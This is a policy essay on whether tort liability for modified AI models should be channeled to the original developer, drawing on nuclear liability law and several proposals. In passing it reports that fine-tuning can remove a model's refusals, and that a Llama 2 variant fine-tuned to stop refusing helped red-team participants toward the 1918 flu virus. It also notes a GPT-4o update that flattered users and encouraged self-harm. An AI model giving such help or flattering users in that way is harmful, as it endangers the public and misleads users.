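# Channeling liability for modified AI models to the original developer

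## Modified models and the basic rules of liability

Developers of general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, are rarely the last to modify them. They sell access to a model or give it away, and other people then train it further, connect it to software that lets it act on computers, and find better ways of using it. The modified model may do things that the original could not do or would have refused to do. If this injures somebody, the victim can sue under tort law, which lets people seek compensation from those who harmed them.

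It is unclear who should be held responsible when someone modifies a freely downloadable model for harmful purposes, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with advisers from more than thirty countries and international organisations. A channeling rule would settle this before any accident happens by directing every claim to one party, as nuclear law does with the operator of a reactor. For AI, that party would be the organisation that trained the original model, regardless of who modified it afterwards. Rival proposals would divide the loss among everyone who contributed to it, or would exempt those who publish models for anyone to download.

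### A running case

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose language model and publishes its weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A small firm with $5 million in assets downloads them and builds a security-testing product, which clients use to attack their own computer systems so they can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. One client uses it on a hospital network without the hospital's permission. The network goes down, and the outage costs $1 billion.

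The company is the original developer, and the model as it published it is the base model. The firm is a modifier. The customer, who put the modified model to use, is the deployer. As is typical of the harder cases, only the customer did anything plainly wrong. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that a modifier can unintentionally raise the risk from a model by making a legitimate improvement that is also useful for causing harm.

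### How a modification adds ability

A model's abilities depend on its weights, which training sets. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes the basic procedure. A learning algorithm feeds the model an input, compares the output with the correct one, and adjusts the weights to bring the next output slightly closer. After a huge number of rounds, the model can predict how almost any text continues. Further training builds on that skill so that the model can follow instructions and solve problems.

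Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specialized dataset. The firm might collect several thousand pieces of faulty code, pair each with a working attack on it, and train the model on the pairs until it can attack code it has never seen. Or it might have the model try to break into practice machines and reinforce the reasoning that succeeded. This trial-and-error method suits tasks where a computer can check the result, such as whether a break-in worked.

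Fine-tuning also affects the model's safeguards. The company presumably trained its model to refuse requests for help with hacking. The firm will want to remove some of those refusals, because a security tester has to attack systems, but it may also remove others by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training.

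Scaffolding changes the software around a model without changing its weights. A bare language model only takes in and produces text. The firm's software gives it a terminal that runs its commands, a file for notes, and a loop that feeds the result of each command back to the model and prompts it for the next one. A model that could only describe an attack can then carry one out over several hours, trying another route whenever a step fails.

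Elicitation means finding prompts and methods that bring out abilities a model already has. The firm's engineers may discover that the model spots far more weaknesses if they tell it to write out its assumptions about the code first, give it more computing time to reason, or run it fifty times and keep the best attempt. None of these methods changes the weights. Elicitation is still a problem for the company because, as Ramakrishnan notes, the most effective methods may be discovered only after release. A company could test its model carefully, find no strong hacking ability, publish the weights, and learn a year later that the model already had that ability when it was released.

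In practice these methods are hard to separate. A short round of fine-tuning may teach the model something new or only unlock an ability it already had from its original training, and a good scaffold works partly by asking the model better questions. Small changes like these sometimes bring large gains. So when the firm's product breaks into the hospital network, it is not obvious how much of the ability came from the company and how much from the firm.

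### What the original developer can see and stop

If the company had kept the model on its own servers (a hosted model) instead of publishing the weights, the firm could still have built its product. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The firm would send in its training examples and use the altered copy, which would stay on the company's machines. The firm's scaffolding would run on the firm's own computers and call the model over the network.

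Under this arrangement, every request passes through the company's systems. The company could check who the firm was before giving it access to the model's security capabilities. It could also screen requests automatically, watch for fine-tuning jobs meant to remove refusals, and suspend suspicious accounts. During the attack, it might notice commands aimed at a hospital and stop responding to them, which would disable the product partway through the attack. If it found a flaw in the model, it could fix it for all users at once.

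It might also miss the attack entirely. Ramakrishnan calls these protections "decidedly imperfect", and Tse and colleagues observe that even a hosting company sees little of what its customers do with a model's output. Commands that probe a consenting client may look much like commands that probe a hospital, and the company does not receive the client's consent form.

In the case as it stands, the company has published the weights, and the firm runs its copy on hardware that the company does not control. The company receives no requests to monitor and does not know that the firm or its customer exists. It may have released filters alongside the model to block dangerous questions and answers, but the firm can leave them out. The company can publish a corrected version, but this helps only if the firm installs it. It can also ask the websites that distribute the model to take it down, which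 will deter casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can keep using and sharing it. The firm's modified version can spread in the same way.

Two releases by OpenAI show the difference between hosted and open-weight models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published, and puts that model's downloads from one website at more than 3 million a month.

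Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, training data and code anyone may use for any purpose. Between these extremes, a developer can give the weights to a few trusted researchers and offer everyone else an API, or widen access in stages and watch what happens. Some developers publish weights under a licence that restricts their use. Such a licence could forbid attacks on hospitals, and the developer could perhaps sue over a breach, but the licence gives it no means of detecting one.

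The company has nearly all of its control over an open-weight model before publication. It can choose what to train the model on, test how others might modify it, and decide whether to publish it at all. There are good reasons to publish. A hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside server can run an open-weight model on its own machines, and researchers can study the model's internal workings, not just its answers.

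### The terms of liability law

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. To win against the company, the hospital network would have to show that a careful developer would have acted differently, perhaps by testing what the model could do after fine-tuning, and that this would have prevented the outage. The company would reply that the customer's misuse was the real cause. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that American courts now tend to accept that defence only if the defendant could not have foreseen the misuse. It adds that "foreseeability" is a flexible concept, which different states may well interpret differently. The hospital network could also bring a negligence claim against the firm, for instance for selling an attack tool without checking who was buying it.

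Strict liability applies regardless of how careful the defendant was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off your hand. The neighbour owes you compensation however good the cage was. Under strict liability, the hospital would still have to prove that the company's model caused the outage, but not that the company had been careless. Ramakrishnan writes that ordinary negligence is currently the only kind of liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. Some states may come to treat models as products, and product liability is partly strict.

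When more than one party is liable for the same loss, joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole sum from any one of them. If a court held the company, the firm and the customer all liable, the hospital could collect the entire $1 billion from the company. Lehman and Phelps explain in *Joint and Several Liability* that when one defendant cannot pay, the others must make up the difference. But as the Law Commission of Ontario stresses, the victim must first prove the case against each defendant separately, so a company that had broken no duty would owe nothing.

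A party that has paid damages has a right, called contribution, to recover a share from the others responsible. After paying the hospital, the company could pursue the firm and the customer for their shares of the $1 billion, but it would recover only what they could afford to pay.

Apportionment means dividing a loss by fault or by causal share. Suppose a court put 10 percent of the blame on the company, 50 percent on the firm and 40 percent on the customer (the percentages are invented). Under joint and several liability, those shares would only determine what the three could claim from one another after the hospital had been paid. NAMIC's *Joint and several liability*, a statement by an American insurers' association, recommends proportionate liability instead. Under that rule, the shares would also cap what the hospital could collect from each of them. The company would owe only $100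 million, and the hospital would bear the risk that the others could not pay.

With $5 million in assets, the firm could cover only half of one percent of the hospital's loss. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it is too poor to pay the damages it causes. Such a party also has less reason to take care. Suppose the firm's product has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the firm can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is $5,000 a year. A $50,000 precaution that removed the danger would be worthwhile for society, but the firm would have no financial reason to take it if its only motive were fear of a lawsuit.

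Channeling directs all claims for a kind of accident, or their cost, to one party chosen in advance. Under a rule that channeled liability to original developers, the hospital would bring its claim against the company without having to establish whether the customer, the firm or the company was most to blame. If the rule also protected the firm and the customer from suit, the company's liability would be exclusive. Channeling is often combined with strict liability, which is a separate rule about what the victim has to prove.

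### Three answers

*The original developer pays.* The hospital recovers its $1 billion from the company, whatever the firm and the customer did. In the pure form of this rule, the company bears the whole loss. In a milder form, the company could later recover part of it from the firm or the customer, especially if the customer meant to do harm.

*The parties share the loss.* A court divides it according to what each party did. This is closest to how tort law ordinarily works. Mark Lemley, a law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Section 230 Won't Be a Savior for Generative AI*, expects liability to fall generally on whoever deploys the technology. The deploying company might then have a claim against the model's developer, depending largely on what fine-tuning the company had done.

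Publishing the model's weights does not by itself make the company liable for what strangers do with the model, so the hospital must seek compensation from the firm and the customer.

The table shows how much of the $1 billion each party would finally bear under each answer, in millions of dollars. It uses the invented percentages above and assumes that the company can pay in full, the customer has nothing, and the developer-pays rule is exclusive.

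| Rule | Company | Firm | Customer | Hospital network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer pays | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parties share, joint and several | 995 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Parties share, proportionate | 100 | 5 | 0 | 895 |
| Publisher of weights spared | 0 | 5 | 0 | 995 |

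## How nuclear law places liability on the reactor operator

Channeling comes from the nuclear industry, where it solved a commercial problem in the 1950s. If a reactor releases radiation, the company running the plant is liable, even when a faulty part caused the accident. Channeling shields the companies that designed the reactor and supplied its parts.

### Why suppliers and insurers wanted channeling

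Until 1954 the American government was responsible for every nuclear facility in the country and liable if anything went wrong. That year it decided to let private companies own and operate reactors. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' history of the rule, the tort law of the time would have let victims sue anyone involved, including designers, contractors and manufacturers. A manufacturer that earned $200,000 on a set of pumps could have faced claims for hundreds of millions of dollars if one of them failed and the reactor melted. Few companies wanted to invest on those terms. American suppliers also hoped to sell reactors in Western Europe but were unwilling to risk lawsuits over accidents there.

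Insurers had very few reactors to spread the risk over, little premium income, no reliable way to predict accidents, and the prospect of catastrophic losses, according to a draft report to Congress. Hanson, then chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, approved the draft in *Response Sheet* (2021). Because of these problems, insurers formed pools in which many companies each took a share of the same risk, but the most they could offer in 1957 was $60 million in coverage.

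If every company in the supply chain had needed its own policy, the insurers would have had to divide their $60 million among those policies in advance, because one accident could have led to claims against the operator's, the designer's and the pump maker's at once. A single policy held by the operator could provide the full amount. It also spared the suppliers the cost of insurance, which they would presumably have added to their prices.

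### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957 to guarantee money for victims and to remove the threat of enormous claims that was keeping private companies out of the industry. At first the operator bought $60 million of insurance and the government promised up to $500 million more. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's promise with money from the industry, and since 1982 the promise has effectively no longer applied to large reactors. The current rules for large reactors have three financial parts.

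Under the U.S. Code, the operator of a large reactor must buy as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current amount as $500 million per site. The average premium for a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million in 2025. A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all these policies. Ordinary property insurance excludes nuclear accidents, so people living near a plant cannot claim on their home insurance.

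If the damage exceeds $500 million, the operators of all the country's large reactors share the excess, whether or not they had anything to do with the accident. Each pays a "retrospective premium", so called because it is due only after an accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the maximum premium at about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this provides up to about $15 billion.

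Suppose an accident causes $5 billion of damage. The insurers pay the first $500 million, leaving $4.5 billion, or about $47 million for each of the 95 reactors. Operators can pay this in instalments of no more than $24.7 million a year, so they would need two years. If an operator fails to pay, the NRC can cover the debt temporarily. It can require terms that let it recover the money from the reactor's revenues or revoke the operator's licence.

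Insurance and retrospective premiums together provide about $15.5 billion for one accident, or $16.3 billion with a 5 percent surcharge, and the industry's liability is capped at that amount. For damage beyond the cap, Congress has committed itself to "take whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public, but the Act does not specify where the money would come from. Congress could tax the industry or use public funds. If a court finds that the damage may exceed the cap, it must approve any payments beyond the first 15 percent of the available money. Its plan for distributing the rest must allow for illnesses that may not appear for years.

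Operators of reactors below 100 megawatts pay no retrospective premiums and need at most $74 million of insurance. One such policy could cover a whole plant of six 77-megawatt reactors. The government pays for damage above the required insurance, up to a total of $560 million.

An operator that causes a very large accident pays little of the public's losses itself, even though lawyers describe this system as channeling liability to the operator. An operator with one reactor would owe a retrospective premium of at most $166 million, including the surcharge. That is about 1 percent of a $16.3 billion loss, and a blameless operator with one reactor would owe the same amount. Insurers and other operators would pay most of the compensation. The operator at fault would probably also lose the reactor, and it would have to clean up the site, for which the NRC requires separate insurance of at least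 $1.06 billion.

### When victims need not prove negligence

Under the 1957 Act, state law determined whether a victim had to prove negligence. Congress changed this in 1966 by introducing waivers of legal defences, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) explained in a notice after the accident at Three Mile Island. If the Commission declares an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", defendants can no longer argue that they took reasonable care or that the victim was careless, and they cannot claim charitable or governmental immunity. They also cannot rely on a short state time limit if the victim sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause.

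The victim must still prove that they were injured, that the accident caused the injury, and how much money the injury cost them. The waiver does not help someone who deliberately caused the accident, and defendants can still argue that a victim failed to take reasonable steps to limit the damage.

Congress required a declaration as a compromise. It worried that valid claims would spend years in court and that some states might insist on proof of negligence. But there was strong resistance to replacing state law with a new federal tort, and insurers feared nuisance suits over small leaks. So Congress limited the waiver to accidents with a substantial release of radiation and substantial damage outside the site. A whole-body dose of more than 20 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to one person off site would satisfy the radiation test. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criterion II* (1968),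 $5 million of off-site damage meets the damage test, as do five deaths or hospitalisations within 30 days. Courts cannot review the NRC's decision.

The cap on American operators' liability applies to every accident, but the waiver makes them strictly liable only if the NRC makes a declaration. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences therefore slightly oversimplifies when it describes operators as having accepted strict liability in exchange for a cap.

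### Economic and legal channeling

Under American law, the victims of a nuclear accident can still sue the company that made a faulty valve. If they win, the operator's coverage pays, because the Price-Anderson Act protects both the operator and any other company liable for the accident. Lawyers call this economic channeling because it moves the cost to the operator's coverage while leaving other parties legally liable.

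Legal channeling goes further, because victims cannot sue the valve maker at all. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences traces this idea to a 1959 report by Harvard Law School and the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body. The report mainly argued that suppliers lose control of a component once they deliver it, so liability should pass to the operator along with the component. (A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control in a similar way, which makes treating it as the operator harder to justify.) The report also argued that channeling would keep costs down, avoid litigation and encourage investment. Without it, victims might sue suppliers just because suppliers had more money. No other industry had excluded its suppliers from liability like this.

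Two treaties made legal channeling the international norm: the Paris Convention of 1960, which mainly covers Western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, which is open to countries worldwide. Under both, the operator is liable without proof of fault. Victims can claim only from the operator or, where national law allows, directly from its insurer.

The treaties exempt an operator from liability for an accident caused directly by war, civil war or insurrection. The original texts also exempted accidents caused by an exceptionally grave natural disaster, unless national law provided otherwise, but later revisions removed that exception. Under the Vienna Convention, a court may reduce or refuse compensation to victims who contributed to their own injuries deliberately or through gross negligence.

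After paying compensation, the operator can recover the money from someone else, which is called a right of recourse, in two situations. The first is when a written contract expressly gives it that right. The second is when someone caused the accident on purpose, but the treaties then allow recourse only against the individual who acted with that intent. If a supplier's employee sabotaged a pump, the operator could pursue the employee but not, under this exception, the supplier. A supplier that was careless owes nothing unless it agreed to in a contract.

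### India's rule on suppliers

India broke with this norm in a 2010 liability law. The operator still had to compensate victims regardless of fault, up to 15 billion rupees for most reactors, and the government was responsible for any excess. PRS Legislative Research's *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill* lists three grounds on which the operator could then recover what it had paid. Two were the usual ones, a contract and intent to cause damage, and India added the supply of defective equipment or materials. According to Mondaq's *SHANTI Act 2025 key reforms and liability framework*, suppliers could be liable on this third ground even if their contracts did not mention it.

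India had a practical reason for the rule. Its operators were all state-controlled companies, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes that suppliers were likely to have far more money. But the law capped what the operator owed while leaving suppliers with open-ended liability, which Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* calls a key reason foreign reactor companies were reluctant to enter the Indian market.

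In December 2025, India's parliament replaced the 2010 law with the SHANTI Act. Operators can no longer recover from suppliers on the ground that equipment was defective, but only under a contract or for deliberate damage. Operators' own liability is now capped at between 1 billion and 30 billion rupees, depending on the reactor's capacity (the highest cap is a few hundred million dollars). *Back in Play*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that American companies can now compete to sell reactors in India.

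Rathore's *Shared Liability* (2026) argues that India's old rule gave suppliers an important reason to make their equipment safe. A group of retired officials and scientists has challenged the new law, the SHANTI Act, in the Supreme Court. Roy's *Courts can override liability caps under SHANTI Act for nuclear accidents* reports that in August 2026 the court asked the government to respond, and that the chief justice said at the hearing that a statutory cap would not stop the court from awarding fair compensation. The government began consulting on the detailed rules under the Act that same month (World Nuclear News, *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules*, 2026).

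India's experience is good evidence that suppliers care about liability, but much weaker evidence about the rule's effect on safety, because some of the companies it might have made more careful chose not to build reactors there. Suppliers could sell instead to countries that followed the international norm, so India had to compete with those countries for their business.

### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurance cover was available by the time the state's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. Adjusters advanced money to evacuated families for living expenses and asked them to return whatever they did not spend. Families returned several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over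 residents' economic losses.

The insurers paid about $71 million in total, roughly half of the $140 million of primary insurance then in force. According to Hanson's draft report, $42 million of this was compensation and $29 million was expenses, so expenses took about 40 percent of the money even under a system designed to avoid litigation.

The waiver of defences never came into effect. In its *Determination* (1980), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ruled that the Three Mile Island accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence because it had released too little radiation. NRC staff had earlier estimated that nobody in a populated area nearby had received a whole-body dose above about 100 millirem, one two-hundredth of the threshold. According to *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000), by the consumer group Public Citizen, the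 NRC took 21 years to reject the group's petition for a declaration that would help the victims.

About 2,000 people also sued over cancers and other illnesses that they blamed on the accident. In 1996 a federal judge dismissed their claims because they lacked adequate evidence that they had received harmful doses of radiation. In 1999 an appeals court upheld that ruling for the ten plaintiffs chosen as test cases but revived the other claims. The last of the litigation ended in 2003, twenty-four years after the accident. Hanson's draft report finds no detectable health effects on workers or the public.

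A declaration by the NRC would probably not have saved these claims. The plaintiffs would not have had to prove negligence, but they would still have had to prove causation, which they failed to do. Channeling determines who pays for an accident, so it does not help a plaintiff prove that the accident made them ill.

Between 1957 and 2018, insurers handled claims over 243 alleged incidents under Price-Anderson and paid about $522 million. According to the Congressional Research Service, no accident has ever caused damage beyond the primary insurance, so nobody has yet had to collect the retrospective premiums, apply the cap or ask Congress to cover damage above it. The record shows only that the system deals well with accidents small enough for one insurance policy to cover.

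### Fukushima

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan was far larger than that. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami badly damaged the plant, and three reactors released radiation. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion. Hanson's draft report gives a total of more than $200 billion, which appears to include the cleanup.

Japanese law makes the operator exclusively liable and sets no upper limit on its liability. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, victims therefore claimed from the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant. TEPCO could not pay the claims on its own, so the government had to provide financial support. In 2014, a group of claimants sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the reactors. A Tokyo court dismissed the case in 2016 because the law allowed claims only against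 the operator.

Exclusive liability helped the victims because they knew whom to claim from and did not have to show whether the reactors' design, TEPCO's precautions against tsunamis or the government's supervision was to blame. But it also kept them from claiming against three large companies that could have contributed. Although TEPCO's liability was unlimited, without the government's help the victims could have received only as much as TEPCO was able to pay.

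An American operator's liability would have been capped. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar accident involving three reactors at one American site would be $47.8 billion, a little over half of the public damage at Fukushima. Congress would have to decide what to do about damage above the limit.

### How large is the subsidy?

The main objection to Price-Anderson is that its liability cap is a hidden subsidy. Operators do not pay to insure the public against damage above $16.3 billion, so nuclear power looks cheaper than it is. Estimates of the saving vary widely. In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (1990), the economists Dubin and Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year under the rules then in force. In 1998, Heyes and Liston-Heyes corrected an error in the calculation and reduced the figure to about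 $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008).

The subsidy's value is hard to estimate because it depends mostly on how often the very worst accidents happen, and there have been too few of them to say. Hanson's draft report puts the probability of core damage, meaning damage to a reactor's fuel, at 0.05 over ten years. If this covers the whole American fleet, each reactor has about a 1-in-19,000 chance of such an accident each year. If every such accident did $90 billion of damage to the public, about $74 billion would lie above the cap, and the subsidy would be worth about $3.9 million per reactor per year. But Three Mile Island was also a core-damage accident, and its damage was far below the cap. If only one in ten accidents were as bad as Fukushima and the rest stayed below the cap, the subsidy would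 be worth about $390,000 per reactor per year.

The scheme has cost taxpayers very little, as supporters point out, but this does little to answer the objection that it is a subsidy. Fire insurance is valuable to a homeowner even if the house never burns down, and it would be a subsidy if the neighbours provided it for free. A better reply is that the public also benefits, because victims have a guaranteed source of money that they might not have, or might wait longer for, under ordinary tort law.

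### Do suppliers become careless?

The other main objection is that suppliers who will never have to pay for an accident have less reason to spend money on preventing one. This is especially worrying for faults in a reactor's design, which the designer may understand much better than the operator does.

The 1959 Harvard report answered this by arguing that operators, because they are liable, will choose only suppliers with the best reputation for safety. The argument has some merit, since an operator can also lose a very expensive reactor if a supplier's work is faulty. It can inspect parts before accepting them and bargain for a contractual right of recourse. But the argument assumes that operators can recognise a safe design, have several suppliers to choose from, and have a strong enough interest in preventing harm to the public. The American rules weaken that last assumption, because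 an operator with one reactor would pay only about 1 percent of the compensation for an accident that reached the cap.

Congress has sometimes used penalties, rather than relying on operators, to keep other companies careful. The Department of Energy protects the contractors that run its nuclear facilities from the whole cost of liability, but it can fine them for safety violations. The contractors' employees and directors can face criminal penalties if they knowingly and wilfully break nuclear safety rules.

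American suppliers may also have to help pay for nuclear accidents abroad. The United States belongs to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, whose members add to the compensation available after a serious accident in any member country. A 2007 law requires suppliers of nuclear equipment and services to fund the American contribution. They would pay according to a formula, and no victim would have to prove that a particular supplier was at fault. In early 2025 the Department of Energy was still working on the formula.

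## The case for making the original developer answer for modified models

Nuclear law makes the company that runs a reactor pay for accidents and protects the company that designed it. The leading proposals to channel liability for AI would instead make the company that trained the model pay, and some are more lenient toward the businesses that run it. Their supporters apply the reasoning behind nuclear channeling to AI, but argue that it supports holding the developer liable, because the developer knows most about the model and usually has the most money.

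### Why supporters single out the developer

In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Arnold (2023) warned that courts may treat a criminal's alterations to a model as an intervening cause, meaning an event that breaks the legal link between a defendant's conduct and the harm. The original developer would then not be liable, and victims may be left to seek compensation from "small, hostile actors with limited funds". The threat of a lawsuit also does little to deter people who know they are breaking the law. Arnold wanted Congress to place responsibility on "those with the greatest ability to protect and compensate victims".

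Arnold recommended holding developers, and some deployers, strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company in the running case would probably be liable under this rule if the hospital network counted as critical infrastructure.

Arnold also asked Congress to consider strict liability for malicious use of stolen models and published weights. A rule covering only theft would encourage developers to publish their weights. Meta's LLaMA model leaked a week after the company announced it. If Meta had faced liability for leaks but not for publishing, its lawyers could have advised it to avoid liability by publishing the weights itself. Arnold conceded that open publication is a major source of innovation. Suggested compromises included limiting the rule to the largest developers and creating a safe harbour,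 which would let developers apply for protection from liability.

The previous month, *Will Releasing the Weights of Future Large Language Models...* (Gopal et al., 2023), a paper on whether published models could help people obtain pandemic viruses, had proposed insurance for releases of model weights. It reported an exercise in which participants posed as attackers trying to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. Meta's Llama 2 usually refused to help, but a version fine-tuned to stop refusing gave some participants nearly all the key information. The exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it could not show how much the model added.

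Supporters also argue that victims lack access to the evidence they need to prove negligence. The hospital network would have to find out how the company trained and tested its model and which precautions it skipped. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, writes in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of its model legislation, that "victims can't prove what they can't see." Under strict liability, the hospital network would not need to prove anything about those decisions, but it would still have to prove causation, which a modification can make harder.

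Developers can also pass the cost of damages down by contract, for example by letting a firm use their model only if it promises to reimburse them. Arnold expects developers of cutting-edge models to have enough bargaining power to impose such terms on small businesses, which can neither prevent the harm nor pay for it.

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability mainly because of the incentives it creates. Under negligence, a developer that takes every precaution a court would expect has no further reason to worry about lawsuits. Under strict liability it still pays if something goes wrong, so it has reason to look for new precautions, and to hold a model back if it finds none. Holding back matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can do little after publishing them. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research organisation, makes a similar complaint about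 safety rules that depend on a state attorney general proving a developer's plan inadequate, which may lead developers to ask only "what boxes they have to check".

Ordinary damages cannot provide this incentive for the worst disasters, because no developer could pay for them and there might be no courts left to order payment. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of something much worse. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm that nobody could compensate. The expected harm is $100 million. If the same fault has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a small accident first, a court would have to award $10 billion in punitive damages for that accident to make the developer bear the full risk. The main difficulty with the idea is that a real court would have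 to estimate both probabilities, and nobody can do so with much precision.

### Trout's nuclear model for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) makes the proposal closest to nuclear law. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, would have strict, exclusive and limited liability for what Trout calls Critical AI Occurrences, and the law would require them to carry insurance.

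A Critical AI Occurrence is an event that causes catastrophic losses or "easily could have". Trout leaves the exact test open but suggests it might depend on a sum of money, particular technical failures, threats such as biological weapons, or who or what the event affects.

This category includes near misses, so it is broader than the extraordinary nuclear occurrence, which excluded Three Mile Island. An AI accident that came as close to catastrophe as a partial meltdown would probably pass Trout's test even if it did little damage. Trout does not specify who would decide how close an accident had come.

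Trout's version of strict liability works much like the American nuclear waiver. The developer loses most defences based on its own care or on the victim's conduct, but it can still argue that the victim wrongfully caused the accident or failed to limit the damage.

Trout chooses developers to bear liability because, according to the economic research he cites, they can usually prevent accidents more cheaply than the people who operate their systems. Their advantage grows as models become more autonomous and as the gap widens between what developers and operators know. This supports holding developers liable instead of ordinary users, but it is weaker support for holding them liable instead of modifiers, who may know more about their own changes than the developer does.

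He wants exclusivity mainly because it would let insurers commit all their money to one policy, as nuclear insurers did in 1957. He also expects it to reduce litigation, which would help keep premiums down.

Trout argues that a cap on liability need not make developers careless, because each developer's wealth already limits what it can pay. A company worth $20 billion cannot pay $100 billion, whatever the law requires. If the law set the cap at $100 billion and made the company insure itself up to that amount, victims could collect five times as much. Trout also doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects that it would only lead them to do less.

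Whether it would be bad for developers to do less depends on how much of a model's benefit they collect. The LawAI commentary answers the worry about innovation by pointing out that strict liability only makes developers "pay for the harm they cause". A model that does more good than harm should then still be worth building. But suppose a model brings society $10 billion in benefits and $3 billion in expected harm, and its developer earns $2 billion from it. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $1 billion and would not release the model, even though society would be $7 billion better off with it. Trout defends his cap partly on the ground that frontier AI may have large benefits that its developers do not collect.

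Trout's scheme relies mainly on compulsory insurance, which provides money that a developer may not have and corrects for optimism. Suppose three developers could each earn $1 billion by releasing similar models, and the true expected harm from each model is $2 billion. They estimate the harm at $500 million, $2 billion and $3.5 billion. Their average estimate is right, but only the most optimistic developer goes ahead. Economists call this a winner's curse. If the developer first had to buy insurance from an insurer with a more accurate estimate, the premium would make the release unprofitable.

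Trout also expects insurers to act somewhat like regulators. They would probably have to pool their money to cover such large risks, and a pool has no competitors who might profit from the safety research it pays for. He cites nuclear power as an encouraging example. Specialist engineers working for insurers regularly inspect the plants, and the utilities' own mutual insurer requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry safety body that also inspects plants. The institute once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by telling the company's board and the NRC about unheeded warnings.

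Trout does not discuss models that other people have changed. This is a serious gap under exclusive liability, because the hospital can sue only whoever counts as the developer. If the company is still the developer of the firm's version, the hospital can sue a party with money and insurance. If fine-tuning makes the firm the developer of a new model, the hospital can sue only the firm, which is worth $5 million. Trout's reasons for wanting insurance favour keeping the company liable.

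Insurers would then have to price the risk of modifications made by strangers. They could inspect the company's laboratory before it published a model, but afterwards, unlike with a power plant, they would have no facility to inspect. They would probably charge much more to cover an open-weight model than a hosted one, if they covered it at all.

The size of the policy is another problem. A $200 billion cap would be about twelve times what the whole American nuclear industry can provide after almost seventy years of experience. Trout envisions government reinsurance or indemnity for risks that private insurers cannot cover, so taxpayers could bear much of the worst losses, as they might with nuclear power.

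### The ARCH Act

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model bill that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026 for state legislatures to adopt, deals directly with modified models. It classifies developing, training and releasing frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity. American law already applies strict liability to such activities, including blasting and storing explosives.

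The Act covers only catastrophic harm, meaning at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months. Deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models. In the running case, the hospital network would probably rely on the infrastructure clause, since the cost of an outage is not obviously property damage.

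Only a "frontier AI developer" can be liable. This is a company that has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The bill puts the number in square brackets, presumably so that each state can choose its own.

The threshold applies to the company's past training runs, so the Act would also cover a smaller model from the same company that had not passed the threshold itself, as long as that model could handle at least two kinds of mental work and could cause a catastrophe. In the institute's summary, the model itself must have passed the threshold, but the text of the Act would presumably prevail in court. Under either version, a company that built an equally dangerous model with less computing power, and had never done a larger training run, would not be liable under the Act.

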